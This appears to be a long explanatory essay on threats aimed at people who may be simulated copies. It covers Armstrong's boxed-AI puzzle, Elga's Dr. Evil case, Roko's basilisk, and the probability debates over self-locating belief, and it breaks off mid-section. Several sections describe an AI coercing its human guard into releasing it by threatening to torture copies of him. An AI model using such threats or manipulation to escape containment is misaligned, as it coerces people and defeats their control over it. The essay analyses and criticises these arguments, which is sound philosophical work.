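# Could you be in an AI's test? Simulated people, self-doubt and the credibility of threats

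## The question and the ideas it needs

A simulated test is a simulation of a person in a particular situation, which someone runs to see or influence what the person does. If an AI could simulate a person in enough detail, the simulated person would have the same memories and feelings as the real one and believe he was the real one. The real person's confidence that he is real rests on the same kind of memories and feelings, so he may have to ask whether he is the one in the test. This question matters most when the AI makes threats, because an AI that controls a simulation can do things to the person inside it that it could never do to the person outside.

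In a typical case, an engineer is guarding a very capable AI on a computer with no connection to the outside world, and they can communicate only by text. The AI writes that it is running a million exact copies of him and will torture them unless he lets it out. The engineer answers that he does not care about copies. The AI replies that it started them five minutes ago, that every one of them is reading this same message, and that he should consider how likely he is to be the real engineer. Scott Alexander tells roughly this story in *The Hour I First Believed*, based on a puzzle by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Alexander expects that all million and one engineers would probably want to obey. Only the original, who is outside the simulation, can let the AI out. The AI uses the copies, whose experiences and memories feel exactly like his, to make him doubt that he is the original.

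### Simulated tests and simulated universes

This differs from the better-known idea that the whole universe is a computer simulation, which Nick Bostrom's simulation argument made a subject of serious philosophy. If the universe is a simulation, it contains everyone and all of recorded history, nobody need be a copy of someone else, and your childhood still happened to you. A simulated test may contain one person for the length of one conversation, and the childhood that this copy remembers happened to somebody else. The test also takes far less computation, since the computer has to simulate only a mind, a body and whatever the engineer would see and hear in one room. And the AI is running it for the sake of a decision he is about to make.

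How seriously the engineer should take the doubt depends on a distinction the philosopher Adam Elga draws in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. You can imagine a possible world in which a brain in a vat has experiences just like yours, but Elga thinks it would be absurd to find that as likely as your ordinary view of your situation. The case is different if you are sure that your own world contains a second person whose experiences match yours at this moment. Then you know that both of you exist, but not which one you are. The engineer is in that position only if he believes the AI. Until then, he has to judge whether the copies exist from ordinary evidence, such as the size of the computer, because the AI could easily display the same message without having made any.

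### Behavioural models and emulations

Whether a simulated test has anyone inside it depends on how the AI simulates the person. A behavioural model predicts what a person will say or do without reproducing their mind. An emulation reproduces the workings of a particular mind and, on some views, its experiences.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating one with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary model can't do this because a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the brain of the person who wrote it. The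 report calls the diary model a "simulation", following *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), in which a simulation matches only a system's outward results and an emulation also matches its internal causes. Most people would also describe an emulated person as simulated, so "behavioural model" is a less confusing name for the diary model.

Only an emulation gives the engineer a reason to ask whether he is the copy. He sees the screen and is probably frightened, so he is having experiences. A behavioural model has no experiences, so if the AI has nothing better, he cannot be the copy, however many times the AI runs the model. The model might still harm him by helping the AI choose the message most likely to work on him.

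How well a system imitates a person is a separate question from whether it has experiences. Sandberg and Bostrom's list of possible achievements of brain emulation includes a system that could pass a "personalized Turing test", meaning that people who know the original cannot tell its answers from his. They list a system that is conscious in the way the original is as a separate achievement, and they say it is not obvious how the two relate. In their view, the imitation requires no strong metaphysical assumption, but consciousness requires one, that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials, in silicon as well as in neurons. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept that the AI could imitate the engineer perfectly and still deny that the engineer might be the imitation. Someone who is unsure of it should think it less likely that he is a copy, but cannot rule it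 out.

### Credence and self-locating belief

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Elga's example is a baseball fan who is unsure whether the Yankees or the Dodgers won the 1955 World Series but thinks the Yankees more likely. His credence in the Yankees might be 70%. (The Dodgers won, which makes him unlucky and not necessarily unreasonable.)

The fan is uncertain about what happened in the world, whereas a self-locating belief is about who, where or when you are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) begins with a story from the philosopher John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized he was that shopper. Perry had already believed that somebody was making a mess, but only when he came to believe that he was making it did he stop and rearrange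 the sack. The encyclopedia compares this kind of ignorance to having a complete map without the "you are here" arrow. An engineer who believes everything the AI has written is in the same state, because he believes there are one original and a million copies but can't tell which of them he is.

The engineer might object that he remembers being the original, because he remembers taking the job and driving to work that morning. Elga answers objections of this sort with the example of O'Leary, who spends the night in the locked trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first time. When he wakes, he remembers no earlier awakening. He should not conclude that it is one, because he would remember none at two either. Memory is normally good evidence, but it cannot settle a question when someone knows he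 would have the same memories whichever answer was true. In the same way, the engineer's memory of driving to work cannot show that he is the original if a million copies share it.

### Threats, deterrence and commitment

A threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply, as when a union tells an employer that it will strike unless wages go up. The economist Thomas Schelling explained much of how threats succeed or fail. He received half of the 2005 Nobel economics prize for using game theory to study conflict and cooperation (Nobel Prize, *Thomas C. Schelling*).

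Deterrence means preventing an act by making its expected consequences bad for whoever would do it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling points to people who cross busy streets against the lights and stop trucks by walking in front of them. A collision would hurt the pedestrian much more than the driver, but that hardly matters as long as the driver believes the pedestrian will keep walking.

This kind of belief makes a threat work, and a threat is credible to the extent that its target has reason to believe the threatener would carry it out. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis of whether states could deter each other from building dangerous AI, divides credibility into capability,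 the means to carry out the threat, and will, the resolve to do so despite the consequences. The man on the porch plainly has the capability, so his bloodshot eyes are evidence of will.

People who lack bloodshot eyes can use commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action so that others must take it as given. Schelling describes a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he merely says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he signs a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more, and he shows the seller the contract. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which exceeds the house's value to him. The seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled getting this idea in graduate school from reviews of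 a game theory book he had not read.

Some threats only tell the other side what the threatener would want to do anyway, as when a shop warns that it will match a rival's price cut. Schelling considers threats difficult when the threatener would have no incentive to carry them out. Torturing the copies looks like such a threat, because once the engineer has refused, the torture would use computing time without freeing the AI. He can reasonably doubt that the AI would do it, unless it has committed itself to doing so and can show him that it has. An AI that expected to threaten other people later might have another motive, since carrying out one threat makes the next more believable.

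The engineer's case is also harder for the AI than ordinary deterrence, because the AI wants him to act rather than refrain from acting. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act. Such threats need a deadline and an especially clear assurance that the target will be safe if he complies. If a copy of the engineer agrees to release the AI, he releases nothing, and the conversation he was made for is over. Alexander doesn't explain why the AI should then treat the copy well, or keep him running at all.

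### The argument

Put together, these ideas give an argument with five premises:

1. The AI can make copies of the engineer.
2. A copy cannot tell that he is a copy.
3. The original should therefore doubt that he is the original.
4. He cares what happens to him if he is a copy.
5. The AI would carry out the threat.

So he should give in.

Neuroscience, estimates of computing power and experiments on modelling people at present count heavily against premise 1. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded the activity of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once in single-cell detail. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its connections is about one cubic millimetre, in which researchers have fully checked 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000 cells. This imaging also requires cutting the brain into very thin slices after death. A future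 AI might have better methods, but one that knows the engineer only through text has the same difficulty as the model trained on a diary.

The evidence on premise 2 is arguments about what a person could check from the inside and observations of AI models in situations that may be tests. Thought experiments and probability theory bear on premise 3, including how strong the doubt should be. O'Leary's case supports some doubt but doesn't show how much.

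Philosophical work on personal identity bears on premise 4, and surveys can show what people say they would care about. Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as an open philosophical question whether a person has reason to be as concerned for his emulation as for himself. Premise 4 does not require a yes, because the engineer can answer no and still fear that he is already the emulation. A completely selfish man therefore has as much reason as anyone to accept the premise.

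Game theory is the main source of evidence on premise 5, with some help from the history of threats between people and between states.

The step from the premises to "he should give in" belongs to decision theory, and it depends on a comparison that the premises leave out. Let *p* be the engineer's credence that he is a copy and *q* the probability that the AI would torture a copy who refused. Let *H* stand for how bad the torture would be for him, and *C* for how bad it would be to let the AI out. On the simplest reckoning he risks *H* only if he is a copy and does the damage *C* only if he is the original, so he should give in when

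*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If he thinks he is equally likely to be the original or a copy, and gives the AI one chance in ten of carrying out the threat, the torture would have to be more than ten times as bad as the AI's release before he should give in. If he believes there are a million copies and thinks he is equally likely to be any of the million and one engineers, *p* is so close to 1 that even a very small *q* may be enough. This is why the AI claims to have made so many. But the formula treats his choice as if nobody else were making it. If the original and the copies all reason in the same way, they all give in together and the AI certainly gets out. Decision theorists disagree about whether he should take that into account.

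## Thought experiments about threats to someone who may be a copy

Philosophers and bloggers have told several stories like the engineer's. A writer can assume some of the five premises and see what follows from the others. If changing one detail changes the conclusion, the argument depended on that detail. The stories are not evidence that anyone could make the copies or would bother to hurt them, because the writer assumes both.

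### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In Elga's 2004 story, Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to launch a bomb that would destroy the Earth. He receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force that doesn't address him by name. The Force writes that it has just created a duplicate of Dr. Evil, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation in its "skepticism lab". Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so both are now reading this letter. If Dup does what would amount to surrendering within the next ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

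The letter doesn't name its recipient because "Dear Dr. Evil" would mislead Dup, and if the Force sent the two men different letters, their experiences would no longer match.

The Force cannot hurt Dr. Evil himself, and he might have prepared an answer before the letter came. He is certain that he is Dr. Evil and that nobody can get into his battlestation, and he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. By his reasoning, any duplicate the Force makes ought to be just as certain that he is Dr. Evil, and will have the bad luck to be wrong.

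But he might also reason that Dup is in exactly the same state as he is, so he can't be sure which of them he is. If he is Dup and holds out, the Force will torture him. His evil plans are not worth that risk, so he should surrender.

Elga thinks only the reasoning that ends in surrender is correct. He uses an imaginary coin toss to argue that, after reading the letter, Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be Dup or Dr. Evil. In the inequality for the engineer's choice, *p* is then one half, and *q* is 1 because the Force is honest. Dr. Evil should therefore surrender if the torture would be worse for him than losing his plans.

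Elga's story assumes that Dr. Evil believes in technology for duplicating people but not for inventing memories from scratch. He can therefore trust his memories of growing up as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, while doubting that it happened to him. Elga compares him to someone who has received another person's childhood memories in a transplant, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. The recipient can be confident that somebody held that bear and that it was somebody else. In the same way, Dr. Evil can doubt who he is without doubting that there is a battlestation on the moon.

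Elga assumes that the Force can make a duplicate, that the duplicate cannot tell he is one, and that the Force will do what it says. Dr. Evil is selfish, so he minds being tortured. That leaves the premise Elga wants to examine, that Dr. Evil should doubt who he is. Surrender is also easy to accept in this story because the people making the threat are trying to save the Earth, whereas the engineer would be letting out an AI that has just threatened to torture a million people.

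### The brain race

Elga is "not entirely comfortable" with his own conclusion, because Dr. Evil could have protected himself. Suppose he had installed 300 brains in vats in his battlestation, each in a state matching his own and each to be tortured if it surrendered. When the letter arrived, he could be Dr. Evil, Dup or any of the 300 brains. He should be more than 99% confident that he was one of the brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could give him reason to surrender again by making 3,000 brains of its own that it would torture for refusing, but Dr. Evil could respond by making millions more.

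Elga credits Stephanie Lewis with the name "brain race". It bothers him that the fate of the Earth should depend on which side has made more brains. Having more vats gives Dr. Evil a better reason to go ahead with blowing up the Earth, even though it doesn't improve the case for doing so.

An anonymous referee doubted that the defence would work. Dr. Evil believes the brains exist only because he remembers installing them, the referee argued, and if he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he is the man who installed them. Elga replies that the memory is good evidence that Dr. Evil installed the brains, but no evidence that the person remembering it is Dr. Evil, because every brain in the vats remembers it too.

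A reader who finds the brain race absurd could deny that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be Dr. Evil or Dup, or could accept this and deny that he should act on it. That reaction alone does not show where the argument goes wrong, if it does. Elga treats what Dr. Evil should believe and what he should do as separate questions, and most of his paper is about belief.

### The maintenance man

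The doubt can arise without a threat. Elga retells a story by the philosopher Hartry Field about a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats. He notices that all the brains are receiving their sensations from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats".

Field thought this man could reasonably wonder whether he was a brain in a vat. Elga agrees, as long as the man is confident that some of the brains are in states he could not distinguish from his own. If there are very many such brains, he should be confident that he is one of them.

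Elga lets you all but dismiss the ordinary brain-in-a-vat story, which would make many of your beliefs false. The maintenance man can't dismiss the possibility on those grounds. He already believes that there are brains in vats, that a program is feeding them sensations and that a man is dusting them. He could be right about all of this and still be one of the brains rather than the man. He also has ordinary evidence that he might be one, from a label that nobody wrote to frighten him.

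### Armstrong's puzzle

Stuart Armstrong's "The AI in a box boxes you" (2010) is the puzzle behind the engineer's story. An AI tells a man called Dave that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each of them for a thousand subjective years. So far, the copies are like hostages. They would be new people, and Dave has no reason to think he is one of them.

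The AI adds that it will start every copy in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and reproduce all his experiences since. It will torture only the copies who decide not to let it out. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

The five minutes turn a threat to others into a threat to Dave. If the copies' lives began with the torture, anyone calmly reading the message would know that he was not a copy. Because they begin earlier, the copies have the same conversation, read the same threat and hesitate over it as Dave does, so he cannot tell from any of this whether he is a copy. The early start also gives each copy a decision to make before anything bad happens to him. A shorter time would be enough if a copy had Dave's older memories and could read the whole message before deciding.

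In Alexander's retelling, the copies are already running, whereas Armstrong's AI says that it *will* create them if Dave refuses and then replay the five minutes. One commenter concluded that he must be the original, because the AI was still waiting for his answer and so could not have made any copies yet. But a copy in the replay would also see the AI waiting and would wrongly draw the same conclusion.

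The timing also affects whether Elga's indifference principle applies directly. If the copies are already running, Dave's world contains millions of people in his position, and it does. If the AI makes them only after a refusal, a world in which the original gives in contains no copies. The principle compares predicaments within a single possible world, so Dave cannot use it to divide his credence between a world with millions of copies and a world with none. That division also depends on how likely he thinks the original is to refuse.

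Armstrong later asked readers to also consider a case in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. Like the Force's record of honesty, this gives the person threatened a reason to believe the threat. Without it, Dave can reasonably doubt, as many commenters did, that the AI could copy him or would carry out the threat. Those doubts don't help him if he is sure that it can and will.

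The puzzle changed as it spread. In Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation*, the AI no longer has to copy anyone in particular. It has made a trillion simulated beings with memories of their own lives, and it promises endless euphoria to those who obey and threatens the rest with endless torment.

### Copies that need not resemble their target

A commenter on Armstrong's puzzle proposed a variant they considered nastier. The AI says that if you refuse, it will create several million thinking beings who may or may not be like you. It will put each through a conversation like this one and then torture them all, whatever they answer.

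Obeying would not save anyone who was already one of these beings. The argument for obeying is about what your answer would tell you:

- If you say no, the person outside must have said no as well. Either you are that person, or you exist only because that person refused. The AI has therefore made its millions of victims, and you are almost certainly one of them.
- If you say yes, the person outside may have said yes too. In that case the AI made nobody, and you are the person outside.

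"Yes" is therefore better news than "no". Decision theorists disagree about whether good news is a reason to act. The commenter had in mind evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news would be that you had done them.

If this worked, the AI would not need to scan Dave's brain or even watch him closely, which would remove the hardest part of its task. The person outside could belong to another species, for whom humans are characters in a story. The commenter thought that an AI with enough computing power could threaten a whole civilization this way.

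But Elga's principle does not support counting all these beings as people you might be. It covers only people whose predicaments feel the same, and these beings may have nothing in common except a conversation with an AI. Counting them all would require a different rule and an argument for it. In this variant, you also lose the partial trust in memory that Dr. Evil could keep. If the AI may have invented you from scratch, your memories may not be a record of anyone's life, and you have only the AI's word that there is a person outside.

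The same commenter described a case with a reward instead of a threat, which makes the reasoning look stranger. You have a computer that can simulate a huge number of conscious beings, each deciding, as you are, whether to switch on such a computer. If you switch it on, almost everyone in your position is simulated, so you should conclude that you probably are too. Before deciding, you could program the simulation so that everyone in it soon receives a billion dollars, or an afterlife of ten thousand years. By the logic of the threat, switching on the computer should then make you expect the reward.

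The commenter suggested testing this by having a window appear in mid-air five minutes after the choice, but only in the simulations. The test would be of little use to science because a person outside the simulations, the only one who could publish the result, would see no window whether or not the reasoning was sound.

### Roko's basilisk

Armstrong's AI has to state its threat, but in July 2010 a user called Roko posted on the community blog LessWrong about a threat that nobody had made, from an AI that did not exist. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* sets out the argument and its history.

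Roko imagined that people eventually build a benevolent superintelligent AI. It would want to have been built as early as possible because of the good it could do. It might therefore adopt a policy of punishing people who had known about threats to human survival and had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. Anyone who foresaw the policy would have a reason to give more, so the AI would arrive sooner. Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, because they had the best chance of working out what it would do. The argument is called Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because reading the post was supposed to be dangerous.

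An example on the Alignment Forum shows how a threat could work without a message. Two agents, Alice and Bob, live at different times. Bob's program makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows Bob's exact program before he exists, so he never has to contact her.

By the time Bob could punish Alice, the money has either arrived or not, and punishing her can't change that. If he follows causal decision theory, which considers only what an action would cause, he won't waste resources on punishing her. Alice can see this in the program too, so she can ignore him. Roko therefore used timeless decision theory, proposed by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, which lets Bob consider the connection between his decision and Alice's prediction of it.

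Roko offered this argument as a reason never to build such an AI. When another user remarked that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. Many websites later described his argument as an attempt to frighten people into donating. Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) tried to correct that account.

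Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years. Roko had written that one person at the institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky later said that he had never believed the argument but had worried that some variant of it might work, and that he saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. The ban made the argument famous. In 2014 the magazine Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Outsiders assumed that LessWrong's users believed in the basilisk, though most of those who responded had promptly rejected it. Bensinger puts much of the blame for this misunderstanding on the ban, which gave users little opportunity to say that they rejected the argument.

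The most obvious objection is that once an AI exists, it has nothing to gain by punishing people for what they did before. Yudkowsky agreed, but he did not think this settled the matter, because the objection relies on causal decision theory, which he and others thought was mistaken.

He put more weight on what the target would have to know. Alice had read Bob's program, but the AI in question has not been built, so nobody has read its program. The best outcome for such an AI would be for people to believe in the punishment without it using any resources to carry it out. A person would need extremely detailed knowledge of how it reasons to be confident that it would not cheat in this way. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed like this even if they tried. He and others added that people who reliably ignore blackmail give a blackmailer no motive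 to threaten them.

A later post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, accepts that LessWrong's consensus is against the basilisk but finds the usual reasons inconclusive. The objection about knowledge is that someone who cannot tell whether an AI would punish him or only wants him to think it would has very little reason to obey. This objection seems the hardest to answer because it does not depend on which decision theory is correct.

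The basilisk is an AI that could punish living people without copying them, but some retellings add copies so that it can punish the dead. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) quotes a passage from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You* in which the basilisk threatens to make a perfect copy of your mind and torture it for billions of subjective years. According to the argument, the copy would essentially be you, so making it would amount to bringing you back to life.

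Dave's copies worry him because he fears that he is one of them now. Chivers's target may be quite sure that he is the original and still fear for the copy, because he sees it as his own future self. The target can escape this fear by deciding that the copy would be somebody else, but that would not help Dave.

Another post, *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, applies Dave's doubt to the basilisk argument. It leaves out the blackmail and supposes that you may already be a simulated observer who will suffer for giving the wrong answer. Dave has heard about his copies from an AI that claims it can make them, and the maintenance man can see his vats, but a reader of the post has no comparable evidence of being simulated. Elga would allow the reader to give the idea very little credence, as with the ordinary brain-in-a-vat story.

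### How the cases differ

| Case | Who makes the threat | When the copies exist | Does the harm depend on the copy's own choice? | How the target learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Evil | The Philosophy Defense Force | Before the letter arrives | Yes | From a letter he knows to be true |
| Maintenance man | Nobody | While he is dusting | There is no harm | From a label he happens to notice |
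| Armstrong's puzzle | The AI | After the original refuses (already running in Alexander's version) | Yes | From the AI |
| The commenter's variant | The AI | After the person outside refuses | No | From the AI |
| Roko's basilisk, with copies | Nobody yet | Long after the original's choice, if ever | No, it depends on what the original did | By reading or thinking of the argument |

Dup and the copies in Armstrong's puzzle have an ordinary reason to obey, because they will be spared if they do. In the commenter's variant, a copy cannot help himself, and Chivers's copy is created after the only choice that mattered has been made. These two threats have to work on the original in some other way, through what he would learn from his own answer or through his concern for a future copy.

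The targets in these cases also have very different evidence. Dr. Evil has a letter that cannot be false, the maintenance man has a label with no motive behind it, and Roko's readers had an argument on a blog. Dave has only the word of an AI that is trying to get something from him, unless he knows from its design that he can trust it.

Like the engineer's AI, the Force would gain nothing by torturing anyone after a refusal, and Elga avoids this problem only by making the Force perfectly honest. He doesn't say where the skepticism lab is, but if it is on Earth and Dr. Evil launches his bomb, the Force will have little time to carry out its threat.

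## Probability arguments: how likely you are to be the copy

If the engineer knew that the AI was running exactly one copy of him, Elga would tell him to be 50% confident that he was the original. Several philosophers and physicists have attacked the proof Elga offers for this. The engineer's problem is also harder, because he doesn't know whether there are any copies. Two standard rules for handling that uncertainty can give him answers as far apart as 0.1% and 99.9%.

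### Elga's proof

Elga's indifference principle is that similar predicaments deserve equal credence. A predicament is a complete description of a possible world, plus which person you are in it and what time it is. Two predicaments are similar if they belong to the same world and feel exactly the same to the person in them, including any apparent memories.

In the proof, researchers make a duplicate of a man called Al in a duplicate room while he sleeps. The next morning, the two men wake up feeling exactly the same. Al knew the plan beforehand, so when he wakes he wonders which of the two he is.

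Elga adds a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it during the night and duplicate Al whatever the result. The toss has no effect on the duplication, so it shouldn't affect Al's confidence that he is Al, but it gives Elga a known probability to reason from. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%. He knew the coin's chances before he slept and has learned nothing about the toss since.
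2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%, because the researchers made the duplicate either way.
3. Suppose he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. His credence in heads should still be 10%.

Claim 2 makes "tails and Al" nine times as likely as "heads and Al", and claim 3 does the same for "tails and duplicate", so the two tails predicaments are equally likely. By claim 1, their probabilities add up to 90%, so each is 45%. "Heads and Al" is a ninth as likely as either, or 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate".

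| | He is Al | He is the duplicate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% | 90% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Elga regards only claim 3 as controversial, and he defends it by changing the story. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but now they wake Al if the coin lands heads or the duplicate if it lands tails, and they put the other man into a coma. Whoever wakes up therefore has the information in claim 3. Elga argues that this man's credence in heads should be 10%, because it was 10% the night before and somebody was going to wake up in this state however the coin landed.

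The man who wakes remembers being Al, but the duplicate would too, so the memory is no more help to him than O'Leary's was. If it made him confident that he was Al, it would also make him confident that the coin had landed heads. Al could then predict the night before that whoever woke up would be confident of heads, even though Al knew the coin would probably land tails.

In claim 3 both men are awake, while in the coma story only one is. Elga connects them with a version in which both men wake up and the researchers put one of them into a coma five minutes later. Anyone still awake after five minutes has learned the information in claim 3. Shortening the delay to thirty seconds should not change what he ought to believe, and neither should removing it, which gives the original coma story.

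The same argument applies to any two similar predicaments, so an engineer who is certain that a million copies of him exist should have a credence of 1,000,000/1,000,001 that he is one of them.

### Objections to the proof

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that the proof is circular. Suppose Al wakes up in the first coin story 90% confident that he is Al. He then gives "heads and Al" a credence of 10% × 90%, or 9%, and "tails and duplicate" a credence of 90% × 10%, which is also 9%. When he learns that one of these two is true, his credence in heads jumps from 10% to 50%. Claim 3 is false for this man, yet he has broken no law of probability. If *a* is his credence on waking that he is Al, then his credence in heads after learning the information is

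0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)),

and this equals 10% only if *a* is one half. So claim 3 holds only for someone who already divides his credence equally, which is what Elga set out to prove.

Azhar and colleagues also reject Elga's statement that Al learns nothing relevant to the coin. By the time Al wakes up in the coma story, he no longer knows who he is, and he has learned that his identity reveals how the coin landed. Elga replied by email that claim 3 could be a premise if it was credible for reasons other than the indifference principle. They agree that this would remove the circularity, but they don't find the claim appealing independently of that principle.

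Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, compares Elga's reasoning to a famous mistake. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that doesn't have it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, because the host's choice of door depends on where the prize is. Most people think the two closed doors are equally good and prefer to stay (Enßlin and Westerkamp 2018, *The rationality of irrationality in the Monty Hall problem*). In the coma story, the researchers' choice of whom to wake depends on the coin, so Al could learn something about the coin from waking up. Whether he does depends on how confident he was of being Al, which brings the dispute back to the circularity.

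Claim 3 has some independent support. Suppose the researchers repeat the coma experiment on 100 nights. The coin will land tails about 90 times. If everyone who wakes up gives heads a 50% chance and bets on it at even odds, about 90 of the 100 will lose. If they had given heads a 10% chance, they would have turned down the bet.

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, can accept this about the coma story and still reject the proof. When only one man wakes, he doesn't know how the coin landed, and the coin's chances give him good reason to prefer one answer. When both men are awake, there may be nothing left to find out about what happened, since no physical process placed "you" in one of them rather than the other. Adlam concludes that no division of credence between the two men could be more rational than another, so a sensible credence in the coma story need not carry over to the case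 in which both are awake.

Defenders of equal credence often reply that if everyone in your position bet according to it, the results would be best overall. Adlam asks why you should care how the others do. Suppose scientists make five copies of you, number them 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and keep them in comas for a year, feeding each in proportion to its number. When the copies wake up, they must all bet on their own number before they can find out their weight. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should all bet on 1, and two of them will win. If they care more about heavier copies, they should all bet on 10. In Adlam's view, credences of this kind measure how much you care about each of the people you might be, and rationality doesn't require you to care about any particular one.

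On this view, the engineer may be certain that he is the original without being irrational. But a copy who reasoned the same way would be mistaken, and being rational would not spare him the torture. Adlam could reply that this gives the engineer good reason to care about the copies, but does not show that he must care about all of them equally.

### Equal treatment without a number

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, agrees that Al should treat the two possibilities alike but denies that this has to mean 50% each. Weatherson distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but has good reason to give each slot the same precise probability. Nobody has comparable grounds for a precise probability of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks not knowing who you are is more like the nuclear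 case, and that an indifference principle turns ignorance into a precise guide to action.

Al could instead have a range of credences. If his credence that he is Al runs from 20% to 80%, and so does his credence that he is the duplicate, he favours neither possibility. With a million copies, Weatherson's rule would allow the engineer a range from 0 to 100% for being the original, as long as he gave the same range to being each of the copies. He might then find no definite answer when comparing the torture with the AI's release.

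Weatherson uses a horse race to explain what goes wrong in the coma story. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number in a six-horse race. Jane knows this, so her credence that he rolled a two is exactly one in six. She knows nothing about the horses and has no precise credence that horse two will win. Then she hears a party next door and realizes that Mack has won. She now knows that he rolled a two if and only if horse two won, so her credence that he rolled a two becomes as imprecise as her credence that horse two won. In the same way, Al learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. He has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to keep it at exactly 10%.

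The indifference principle also causes trouble when there are infinitely many duplicates. Morgan learns that Dr. Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of her and numbered everyone in invisible ink, starting with 0 for the original. If she is equally likely to have any of the numbers, each must have a probability of zero. But she certainly has some number, so the probabilities should add up to one, and a sum of zeros is zero. To keep the indifference principle, she would have to give up countable additivity, a standard axiom that lets you add up the probabilities of an infinite list of separate possibilities. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti was willing to give it up for this kind of reason.

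Dr. Evil then tells Morgan that everyone is immortal, that he erases their memories every fifty years, and that the number on each right leg counts the erasures. She wonders which of her two numbers is larger. If she learned that her left number was 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible right numbers would be 57 or less, so she should be certain that the right number was larger. By the same reasoning, if she learned that her right number was 68, she should be certain that the left number was at least 68. Any other numbers would lead to the same conclusions, so she knows in advance that her answer will depend on which leg she looks at first.

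The engineer's AI claims to have made only a million copies, so he can divide his credence equally without this happening. Weatherson has another example in which an infinite number of duplicates is possible but has a probability of zero, and the principle still leads to conflicting answers. These cases are good evidence that the principle isn't a general law of rational belief, but weaker evidence against using it for one copy or a million.

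### What is left of the principle

Azhar and colleagues dispute only Elga's proof. They consider equal credence a reasonable default for someone with no reason to favour either possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he values his plans. They report that the philosopher Darren Bradley has defended the principle against Weatherson at length.

Others reject even the default. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that if you believed the future would contain enough handless beings in your present state of mind, the default could make you very uncertain whether you have hands. Elga would presumably accept this consequence, since the maintenance man in his example is in much the same position.

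Later work has not restored the proof. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) concludes that the principle has to rest on plausibility assumptions because the laws of probability do not imply it. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) still counts the justification of any particular self-locating probabilities as a problem, including in arguments about simulations. *Realism about the external world* (2026) raises the problem through the case of a man whom scientists will scan in his sleep and simulate as many slightly altered copies. Physics can describe the one person now and the many later, but that description doesn't include a chance of waking up as any particular one.

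The engineer has reason to worry even if the probabilities aren't exactly equal. If he is sure that a million copies are having exactly his experiences, he needs some reason to think he is the one person outside, and his memories don't provide one. The critics have shown that he could still be confident he is outside without contradicting himself. But consistency is weak support for a belief, since he could just as consistently be 99% confident that he is copy number 7.

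### When the copies may not exist

The engineer has only the AI's word that any copies exist. Let *p* now stand for his credence, on ordinary evidence, that *N* copies exist and feel exactly as he does, rather than his credence that he is a copy. For simplicity, assume that otherwise there are no copies.

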